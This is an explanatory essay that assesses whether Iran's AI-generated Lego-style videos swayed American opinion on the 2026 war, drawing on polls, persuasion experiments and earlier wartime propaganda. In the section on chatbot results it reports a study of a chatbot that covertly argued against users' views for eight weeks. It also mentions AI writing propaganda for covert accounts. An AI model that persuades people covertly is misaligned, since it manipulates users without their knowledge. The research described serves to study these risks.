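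In May the New York Times and Siena asked whether "Donald Trump's decision to go to war with Iran" was right or wrong, and 64% said wrong, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's collection of polls. That is five points worse for Trump than Pew's March result, but the wording may explain part of the gap. Pew asked about a decision by "the U.S.", while the Times and Siena named Trump and used the word "war".

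Support for the war started low and declined slowly in Reuters/Ipsos polls. In late July, one in three Americans backed the war, and most said Trump had not clearly explained its goals, according to Israel National News' *New poll* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *One in three American back US, Iran war* noted that approval had been below 40% since the first strikes, unlike in the opening months of other recent conflicts. DeCamp's *Poll* (2026), published on Antiwar.com, reported that in the days after the November midterms, 71% of respondents, including 51% of Republicans, said they would support Congress passing legislation to end the war.

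| Dates in 2026 | Poll | Question | Against the war | For the war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | PBS News/NPR/Marist | Support or oppose US military action in Iran | 56% | 44% |
| 16–22 March | Pew | Right or wrong decision to use military force in Iran | 59% | 38% |
| 19–23 March | Quinnipiac, registered voters | Support or oppose the US military action in Iran | 54% | 39% |
| 11–15 May | New York Times/Siena | Trump's decision to go to war with Iran was right or wrong | 64% | 30% |
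| Late July | Reuters/Ipsos | Support for the war | A majority | About a third |
| After the midterms | Reuters/Ipsos | Support or oppose Congress passing legislation to end the war | 71% | Not reported |

The rows don't form a single trend, because the pollsters asked different questions. Someone could think in March that the war was right and still want Congress to end it in November.

### Why the videos can't take the credit

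Support for the war probably fell by several points between March and July. The videos were spreading during those months, but petrol prices were also rising, soldiers were dying and the ceasefire was falling apart.

In a second survey, of 3,507 adults from 23 to 29 March, Pew Research Center (2026) found that higher petrol prices concerned Americans more than any other outcome of the war. Majorities also worried about ground troops, heavy military casualties, terrorist attacks at home and a wider war. If Iran did anything to turn Americans against the war, closing the Strait of Hormuz probably mattered far more than the cartoons.

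Party loyalty explains much of the rest. In Pew Research Center's first survey, 88% of Democrats and Democratic leaners called the strikes the wrong decision, while 71% of Republicans and Republican leaners called them right. Change Research's *Voters Question U.S. Military Action in Iran* found a similar split, with 92% of Democrats opposed and 85% of Republicans in favour. Because so many Democrats were already opposed, videos that mainly pleased Trump's critics could change few minds. Some Republicans had turned against the war by November, but there is no evidence that they were watching Explosive Media's videos.

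People may also have shared videos mocking the war because they already disliked it.

Any effect on national opinion would be hard to detect in a poll, as a rough calculation shows. On a generous guess, 21 million Americans, about 6% of the population, saw at least one Lego-style video in March. AEI describes a study of the 2024 election in which a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. That was about four times the average effect of a traditional political ad, so an ad moves voters about one point. If a Lego-style video worked as well as an ad, and a point on that scale is roughly a point in a poll, the videos would have moved national opinion by about 0.06 points. The margin of error in a survey the size of Pew's is around two points.

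This estimate could be too low, because opinions of presidential candidates are unusually firm and people may be easier to persuade about a new war. But even an effect ten times larger would be too small to show up in the polls.

### The nearest experiments

No published study appears to have shown people these videos and measured whether their opinions changed. Such a study wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could recruit a few thousand Americans, show half of them the videos and the other half something unrelated, then ask everyone about Iran and the war that day and again a month later.

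The closest experiment tested Chinese propaganda. For *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) built a copy of TikTok and recruited about 8,600 Americans to use it for four minutes. Some feeds included real videos by influencers who praise China, others included clips from Chinese state media, and the rest had only unrelated videos. Four-fifths of the participants could skip any video, as on the real app.

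Among those people, the influencers' videos raised favourability towards China by 0.21 points on a four-point scale, while the state media videos lowered it by 0.09 points. Neither kind of video affected whether people clicked to sign a petition that commemorated the Tiananmen massacre and condemned the Chinese government. The researchers measured opinions only right after people watched the videos, so they don't know whether the changes lasted.

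Explosive Media may have the same advantage, because it also makes entertainment and doesn't look like a state broadcaster. But the influencer videos with the largest effects showed subjects such as modern cities, fast trains and electric cars, while the state media clips that seemed to do the most damage to China's image included officials criticising the United States and soldiers on parade. The Lego-style videos are as entertaining as the influencers' clips, but they are also full of attacks on America and displays of weapons. The experiment doesn't show whether style or message matters more, because the influencers and state media differed in both.

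People who could skip watched an average of 28% of each influencer video. At that rate, a viewer would stop watching a two-minute rap after about 34 seconds.

Other researchers have found large effects from a single short video. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes a video about immigration reform that moved support for a proposal by 16 points right after people watched it. To judge how well this result would apply outside a survey, the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would remain a day after people saw the video as a YouTube ad they couldn't skip, though a Lego-style video is much easier to skip.

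*Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) calls research on whether AI-generated pictures persuade people "very limited", but it describes a study of deepfake videos meant to discredit a politician. Viewers found the implausible videos less credible than the plausible ones, but even the implausible ones made the politician seem less legitimate. So an absurd video may do some harm to its target.

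Knowing that a message is AI-generated doesn't necessarily keep it from persuading people either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), researchers showed policy messages to more than 1,500 Americans. The messages moved their views by almost 10 points, and labels crediting AI or a human expert made no difference, although most participants believed them (Hedrih, 2026, *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people*). A label saying that the Iranian government was a customer of the videos' maker might work better, but the experiment didn't test one.

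### Why the chatbot results don't carry over

The strongest results on AI persuasion come from text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations and found that AI moved people's views 4.6 points more than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

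The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A two-minute rap contains few facts and can't answer a viewer's objections, so these results give no reason to think an AI-generated cartoon is more persuasive than a hand-drawn one.

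People also have to be willing to listen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. The researchers concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into that kind of conversation.

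Explosive Media also can't force anyone to watch its videos. But the videos are openly one-sided, so they aren't much like a chatbot that hides its purpose, and the one-point result isn't an estimate of their effect.

Short videos may be less persuasive than conversation. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots persuaded people more than campaign videos of 30 to 43 seconds did.

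### Preaching to the converted

Sceptics doubt that much AI propaganda persuades anyone outside a laboratory. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of AI persuasion in the midterms and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, with about 90% of that coming from Republicans, who lost badly. Democrats did about four points better in key races than polls had predicted. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks the laboratory results probably don't carry over to the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, warns that real influence may be harder to achieve.

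The election evidence has the same weakness as the claim that Iran's videos turned Americans against the war. Many things affected the vote, and the Republicans might have lost by more without their ads. Tadepalli also mentions five operations that OpenAI exposed in its first report on covert operations, none of which attracted a significant real audience. Explosive Media clearly did, so if its videos failed to persuade people, it wasn't for lack of viewers.

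Iran's Lego-style videos may still have reached mostly people whose minds they were unlikely to change. Incerti and colleagues cite earlier research that found the Chinese broadcaster CGTN was most persuasive to the people least likely to choose to watch it. Similarly, Americans who enjoy seeing a toy Trump humiliated have probably already made up their minds about him. Emerson Brooking's point about familiar images is the best counterargument, because some people with no interest in politics will stop to watch a Lego figure, though how many did is unknown.

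A video can also be useful to people who already agree with it, because it gives them a joke or an accusation to repeat. No Kings protesters reportedly borrowed the pictures of Trump. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) points out that effects on attitudes and on behaviour don't always match. The videos could have encouraged some people to protest or argue with their relatives without changing their opinions.

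Other critics worry about slower effects. Word In Black reported the view that the humour hides something more dangerous, and that the makers are exploiting rap, a Black American art form rooted in struggle and poverty. Sima Aghazadeh, writing for the NUS Middle East Institute, thinks many viewers shared the videos without taking them seriously, but argues that repeatedly seeing their selective history can make it normal to remember some people's suffering and forget other people's.

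Polls about the war can't show whether the videos made viewers forget or care less about the Iranian government's killing of protesters in January, because someone could oppose the war for good reasons and still forget the killings. A survey could test this by comparing regular viewers with similar people who never saw the videos. Until someone runs one, the worry is reasonable but unproven. The fear that AI content reduces trust in real news is also reasonable but unproven, though fake strike footage seems more likely to do that than cartoons.

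Axios wrote in the spring that "little is known" about the long-term impact of AI-generated propaganda. In October, *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) still left open whether foreign campaigns of this kind influence public opinion at all.

### Pressure on Washington

American voters put pressure on the government. The war was one of the issues that cost Republicans both chambers of Congress, according to RealClearPolitics' *Reagan Institute Poll* (2026). Iran's state broadcaster, PressTV, reported that Americans were three times more likely to reject pro-war candidates (*Poll shows Americans three times more likely to reject candidates supporting war*, 2026).

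No official or member of Congress is known to have changed position because of a video, and the US was still enforcing its blockade in December. YouGov's *Deal or annihilation?* (2026) found in late September that most Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of Iran but had no consensus on how to end the war.

Cables in which three US embassies warned about pro-Iran messages are the best sign of any effect on officials. *Legos at War* takes the cables as evidence of the campaign's "potential effectiveness" abroad. They show that American diplomats, who know their host countries well, were worried. But the diplomats had no way to separate the influence of the videos from anger about the war itself.

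### Iran and the Global South

Al Jazeera's analysts thought the videos were rallying a world audience against America's long history of wars. This is plausible, especially in countries where people have their own grievances against the United States. Viewers there need less persuading than Americans do and have no loyalty to either US party.

There is little evidence on whether the videos changed anyone's mind. Posts by Iran's embassies in Africa and Asia got many likes, but these may not have come from people in the host countries. Nobody seems to have published polls from these countries showing whether people who saw the videos came to think better of Iran.

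In Iran, the blackout kept most people from seeing the English-language videos, though state television showed the film about the Minab school. Aghazadeh expects that Iranians' reactions ranged from pride to cynicism, with disillusioned young people seeing a bitter irony.

The videos' fame abroad may have done more for morale in Iran than the videos themselves did. Government supporters could hear that Western journalists thought Iran was winning and that Americans were turning against the war. In August PressTV's *US popular support for military aggression against Iran at lowest level* (2026) reported the latest fall in American support to an English-speaking audience, and Persian-language state media presumably had good reason to do the same. It would be hard to find out whether this made Iranians more willing to endure the war. Many couldn't get online to answer a survey, and during a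 wave of arrests few would have felt safe telling a stranger what they thought.

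## How the videos compare with earlier wartime propaganda

Analysts disagree about how new the 2026 videos are. Tal Hagin, who studies information warfare, told Axios that the Lego-style ones "are no different than" American liberty posters of the 1940s, because both put a clear message in an attractive form that anybody can understand. 404 Media accepts that the themes are old but thinks the speed and scale are new. America's enemies in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam aimed pamphlets, cartoons and broadcasts at its troops, but little of it reached the United States.

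Gilbert observed in *From Tonkin to Tikrit* that most scholarship on propaganda in world history examines single events, and relatively little traces change over time.

### Broadcasts to American soldiers and their families

Germany and Japan both put English-speaking women on the radio to demoralise American troops. Soldiers called the women on Japanese radio "Tokyo Rose", a name none of them used on air. The best-known "Axis Sally" was Mildred Gillars, an American who worked for German state radio. On 11 May 1944, less than four weeks before the Normandy landings, she played an Ohio mother who dreams that her son dies on a ship in the English Channel. An American court convicted her of treason, and in March 1949 she began a sentence of ten to thirty years.

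Gillars broadcast to families as well as soldiers, making programmes about wounded and captured Americans to frighten their relatives. Japan also broadcast to North America. Little of this material reached people at home. A family needed a shortwave radio and had to choose to tune in to the enemy's station, whereas a TikTok user can come across a Lego-style video without looking for it.

Even the rap songs have a close precedent in Charlie and His Orchestra, a swing band that Nazi Germany's propaganda ministry ran to record American hits in English. Its songs often began with the usual lyrics and then switched to mocking Churchill, Roosevelt or Jews. The Nazis condemned jazz at home as degenerate but used it abroad because Allied listeners liked it.

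Iran has a similar double standard about rap. In April 2024 an Iranian court sentenced the rapper Toomaj Salehi to death after he supported the 2022 protests. The Supreme Court overturned the sentence, and he left prison that December.

### Leaflets about race and class

Friedman's *Race as a Military Propaganda Theme* says that propagandists look for emotional themes and for vulnerable groups on the enemy's side. Racism was an obvious theme to use against the United States. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's page *German leaflet for Black American soldiers* describes one Nazi attempt to exploit it. The Germans wanted Black soldiers to desert or surrender and didn't expect to convert them to Nazism. The leaflet didn't mention the Nazis' belief that Black people were inferior.

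Explosive Media is similarly selective when it shows George Floyd under a policeman's boot but no Iranian protesters under fire. Its videos and the German leaflets both referred to real injustices, and Black soldiers already knew that they were serving in a segregated army.

During the Korean War (1950–53), Chinese propagandists also appealed to class. One Christmas leaflet contrasted a rich man in Florida with the soldier in Korea, who was risking his life while big business made money. Explosive Media's May song about leaders profiting from bombs makes nearly the same argument.

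After the Korean armistice, 21 American prisoners, three of them Black, chose to go to China. One of the three, Clarence Adams, later recorded messages for Radio Hanoi, telling Black soldiers in Vietnam that they were fighting for a freedom they didn't have at home. Adams had spent years as a prisoner and attended political classes, so his case is poor evidence that a leaflet could change someone's mind.

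In Vietnam, the National Liberation Front, which Americans called the Viet Cong, printed a wallet-sized calendar for 1969. Psywarrior's *National Liberation Front (NLF)* reproduces its text, which includes the question "How many more days for you?" and the advice "Get out now - alive!" Leaflets were a slow way to reach the American public. Two North Vietnamese leaflets from 1968, which urged Americans to challenge their government and abandon the war, ended up in the United States because a Navy corpsman named James Pueschel had picked them up and kept them, according to CatalogIt's *Two North Vietnamese Propaganda Leaflets for American Soldiers*.

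Kelsey Atherton places Iran's best videos in this tradition and compares them especially to North Vietnamese pamphlets for Black American soldiers. The pamphlets had a more definite purpose, because a soldier who read one could surrender or desert. An American civilian who watches a Lego-style video can only complain, protest or vote.

These cases also complicate Emma Briant's view that AI gave governments like Iran's a cultural fluency they used to lack. Germany had Gillars, and North Vietnam's best-known broadcaster, Trịnh Thị Ngọ, or "Hanoi Hannah", had learned English partly because she wanted to watch *Gone with the Wind* without subtitles. Governments could already find people who understood Americans, but there weren't many of them, and AI has made some of their skills much easier to get.

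### Cartoons from the big studios

American studios made many war cartoons in the 1940s, but mostly for Americans. In December 1941 the Treasury asked Disney for a film encouraging people to pay their income tax. *The New Spirit*, in which Donald Duck learns that his taxes will pay for weapons, was in cinemas by late January. Disney billed roughly $80,000 for the film and its prints, or about $1.6 million today, and Congress objected to paying it.

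Gallup found that 37% of taxpayers who had seen the film said it made them more willing to pay. People aren't very good at judging what has influenced them, but this is still more evidence than anyone has published about how the Lego-style videos affected viewers.

In another Disney cartoon, *Der Fuehrer's Face*, Donald dreams that he works in a Nazi arms factory. The bandleader Spike Jones had a hit with the cartoon's rude song about Hitler before the film came out on 1 January 1943. Songs insulting an enemy leader were popular in America more than eighty years before Explosive Media put its songs on Spotify.

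The US Army commissioned its own cartoons for soldiers from Warner Bros. They starred Private Snafu, an incompetent recruit whose mistakes taught the audience what not to do. Chuck Jones directed many of them, and Dr. Seuss was among the writers. Mel Blanc, the voice of Bugs Bunny, played Snafu. In *Going Home*, a four-minute film from 1944, Snafu goes on leave and talks too freely about the war.

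Neither studio could have shown these films to ordinary Germans during the war, but Explosive Media makes its cartoons for the American public, in a style borrowed from American films. The imagery in Iran's videos is less new. 404 Media compared an Iranian embassy's AI-generated version of Pixar's *Inside Out*, with demons inside Trump's head, to a Second World War poster that shows Hitler's brain full of skeletons and snakes.

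### War shown as a game

American commanders played footage from bomb cameras at televised briefings during the Gulf War of 1991. On 30 January, General Norman Schwarzkopf showed reporters a vehicle crossing a bridge just before a bomb hit the bridge. The reporters laughed when he joked that the driver was the luckiest man in Iraq. People soon called the conflict the "Nintendo war".

The footage was real but misrepresented the campaign, because fewer than one in ten of the bombs were guided. Guided bombs could also hit the wrong people, as on 13 February, when two of them killed more than 400 civilians in the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad, which American planners had taken for a command centre. The UN mission's account of the Minab strike describes a similar failure, in which the weapon was accurate but the intelligence was badly checked.

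In 2026 the White House added a score from *Call of Duty* to its strike footage, making explicit a comparison with video games that viewers had drawn on their own during the 1991 Gulf War.

Propaganda for the Islamic State, the jihadist group that held large parts of Iraq and Syria, had also borrowed from games. In September 2014 a clip in the style of *Grand Theft Auto* circulated under the group's name, showing attacks on soldiers and lorries. A message with the clip told gamers that the group did on the battlefield what they did on screen. Supporters, rather than the group itself, may have made the clip, so uncertainty about who made such videos also predates the 2026 war.

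Nearly twelve years later, the White House used the same series of games. The Islamic State wanted recruits who would come and kill for it, while the White House wanted Americans to cheer for a war that others were fighting. But both seem to have expected young men to find real violence more appealing when it looked like a game they had played.

### Volunteers for Ukraine

Three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a Polish man named Kamil Dyszewski began making cartoon Shiba Inu dogs for people who donated to the Georgian Legion, a volunteer unit fighting for Ukraine. The donors used the dogs as profile pictures, called themselves "fellas" and named their movement NAFO, a pun on NATO. They mainly mocked Russian officials online.

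In June 2022 the Russian diplomat Mikhail Ulyanov argued with some NAFO members and wrote, "You pronounced this nonsense. Not me." NAFO turned the line into a catchphrase. That August Ukraine's defence ministry publicly thanked the movement, and the minister, Oleksii Reznikov, changed his profile picture to a dog.

Explosive Media initially described itself as a group of friends working for free, which would make it fairly similar to NAFO. Ukraine's government praised NAFO's members, but that didn't make them its contractors. However, NAFO members in Warsaw didn't need Ukraine's permission to get online, and Explosive Media has admitted to having a government customer.

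NAFO became popular before image generators were in wide use, which shows that large numbers of amateurs could ridicule a government without AI. Its members reached few people in Russia, though, because the authorities there had restricted Twitter in March 2022. Iran's video makers had an advantage over NAFO because the US government left Americans free to watch their videos.

### Posters, murals and satire in Iran

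Bajoghli (2026), in *Everything is Shock and Awesome*, calls the videos the "latest iteration" of a tradition of visual propaganda that the Islamic Republic has kept up since the 1979 revolution. Hamid Dabashi and Peter Chelkowski described its early posters and murals in the book *Staging a Revolution*. A famous later mural in Tehran shows an American flag with skulls for stars and bombs falling from the ends of its stripes. The government still uses posters, and those of recent months have mostly threatened Trump, according to il Post's *I poster di propaganda iraniani hanno una lunga storia* (2026).

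Bajoghli, who has studied the Revolutionary Guards' media for almost two decades, remembers the older productions as heavy and mournful, with martyrs in slow motion. Some of their makers had fought in the Iran-Iraq War as teenagers. Younger filmmakers, who grew up online, were more interested in showing Iran as a victor, but their elders told them their work wasn't "serious enough".

She also thinks Iran already had a receptive audience because anger about Gaza had made many viewers distrust Western media. Her claim that references to Karbala have disappeared from material for Western audiences is overstated, since Husayn and his colours appear often in Explosive Media's videos.

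Iranian animators were imagining victories over the United States well before 2026. *Battle of the Persian Gulf II*, an 88-minute film released in 2017, shows Iran destroying an American fleet. Its director, Farhad Azima, had started work on it about four years earlier. In January 2022, four years before Explosive Media's checklist, Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei's official website published an animated threat against Trump, in which a drone attacks him on a golf course in revenge for the killing of General Soleimani.

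On 1 May, Dabashi objected in *Beyond Propaganda* that Western media were dismissing the Lego-style videos as mere propaganda when they had "a long and complex genealogy" in Iranian culture and politics. He praised their "piercing ridicule" of Trump and Netanyahu.

Iran has a rich satirical tradition. A poem usually attributed to the 14th-century writer Obeyd Zakani is about a cat that pretends to repent and then eats the mice who believed it. In 1907 and 1908 Ali-Akbar Dehkhoda wrote a satirical column for the newspaper *Sur-e Esrafil*, until the shah crushed the constitutional movement and had the paper's editor killed. In 2000 the Islamic Republic briefly jailed the cartoonist Nikahang Kowsar over a drawing of a crocodile that readers took to represent a powerful cleric.

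But all three writers mocked powerful people at home, or the kind of hypocrisy found there, and they took much greater risks than Explosive Media. The group has told an interviewer that it doesn't discuss criticisms of its own country with foreigners, so its place in the same tradition is doubtful.

Abo Alasrar, writing a month after Dabashi, in effect replies to him, though she doesn't mention him. She accepts that the videos' criticisms of the US and Israel "aren't entirely without merit", but argues that the videos are still propaganda because the Iranian government commissions them and their makers will only ever show one side. She draws on Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, two philosophers in exile from Nazi Germany, who argued in 1944 that mass entertainment spares people the trouble of thinking. By this reasoning, a viewer enjoying a song about Trump doesn't stop to ask why the government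 might want people to hear it.

She overstates the link to the government, since Mr Explosive admitted to official projects but not to official payment for every video. Commissioned work can also be satire. The US Army paid for Private Snafu, a cartoon character whose name comes from soldiers' slang for the army's habit of getting everything wrong.

A better test is whether the satirists are free to mock their customer. Snafu's writers could mock theirs a little. In Iran, people who mock the government can go to prison, as the singer Shervin Hajipour's case shows. Dabashi is right that the videos have cultural roots, and some of them are good satire of Trump, but neither point makes them less useful to the Iranian government as propaganda.

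### Speed, cost, reach and the sender

The precedents differ a lot on the four things that people usually describe as new.

| Case | Time from event to release | Cost | Reach in the enemy's country | Visibility of the sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy radio in the Second World War and Vietnam | Hours for spoken news | Transmitters and staff | Limited to people who tuned in | Usually clear, though some stations lied |
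| Leaflets in Korea and Vietnam | Probably days or weeks | Cheap to print, harder to deliver | Almost none | Usually clear |
| *The New Spirit*, 1942 | About six weeks from the request | Roughly $80,000 with prints | None intended | Clear |
| Gulf War bomb footage, 1991 | Often within days | Little beyond the military operation | Not its main purpose | Clear |
| Islamic State game clip, 2014 | Not tied to one event | Probably low | Wide, with help from news coverage | Group named, makers unclear |
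| NAFO, from 2022 | Minutes for a joke | Mostly volunteers' time | Small, because Russia restricted Twitter | Movement clear, many members anonymous |
| Lego-style videos, 2026 | About a day at the fastest | Apparently low, but unpublished | Possibly millions of Americans | Group named, government customer hidden at first |

AI sped up animation, but not propaganda in general, since radio presenters could already comment on the day's news. Darren Linvill told RTÉ News that content like Iran's would have taken "a minimum of weeks" a few years ago. Disney needed about six weeks for a film of roughly eight minutes, or around five days per minute. Explosive Media says it can make two minutes in a day with about ten people, which is ten times as fast as Disney. At that rate it could make as many minutes as Azima's film in about six weeks, though a feature film needs far more planning than 44 short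 videos.

AI has made propaganda cheaper to produce, because a small team no longer needs to pay animators, musicians and singers. AI models can also write persuasive posts in dozens of languages at little extra cost, according to *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of how they respond to requests for propaganda. That matters more for Iran's embassies and fake accounts than for Explosive Media, which works mainly in English and Farsi. Social media has cut the cost of delivery, since nobody has to build a transmitter or drop leaflets over a battlefield.

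The larger reach is mostly due to social media. The Islamic State and NAFO both reached large foreign audiences before generative AI was widespread, and an Iranian embassy reached one in 2026 with a plain-text joke about lost keys. AI may have helped the Lego-style videos by making them attractive enough to share, but the platforms delivered them to Americans, whom German and Japanese broadcasters had struggled to reach. Kantz Feder thinks the main change is a digital medium that "repackages tired narratives at scale".

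How openly propagandists identify themselves has changed least. Government posters fit RTÉ's description of older propaganda as formal, centralised and easy to recognise as the work of a state, but a radio station that Britain started in May 1941 did not. The station, Gustav Siegfried Eins, pretended to be run by a patriotic German officer. He swore, insulted Churchill and told obscene stories about Nazi officials, so that German listeners would trust him while losing respect for their leaders. Explosive Media's constant use of the Epstein scandal is a milder version of the same tactic, though the group puts its own name on the videos.

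Social media can still make a clip's sender harder to identify, because people repost it without the original caption. AI is more useful for covert accounts, whose operators can now avoid the clumsy English that used to expose them.

Hagin is therefore right about the message, and 404 Media is right about the speed and scale. Explosive Media could make its cartoons quickly because of AI, but without social media it would have had almost no way to show them to Americans.
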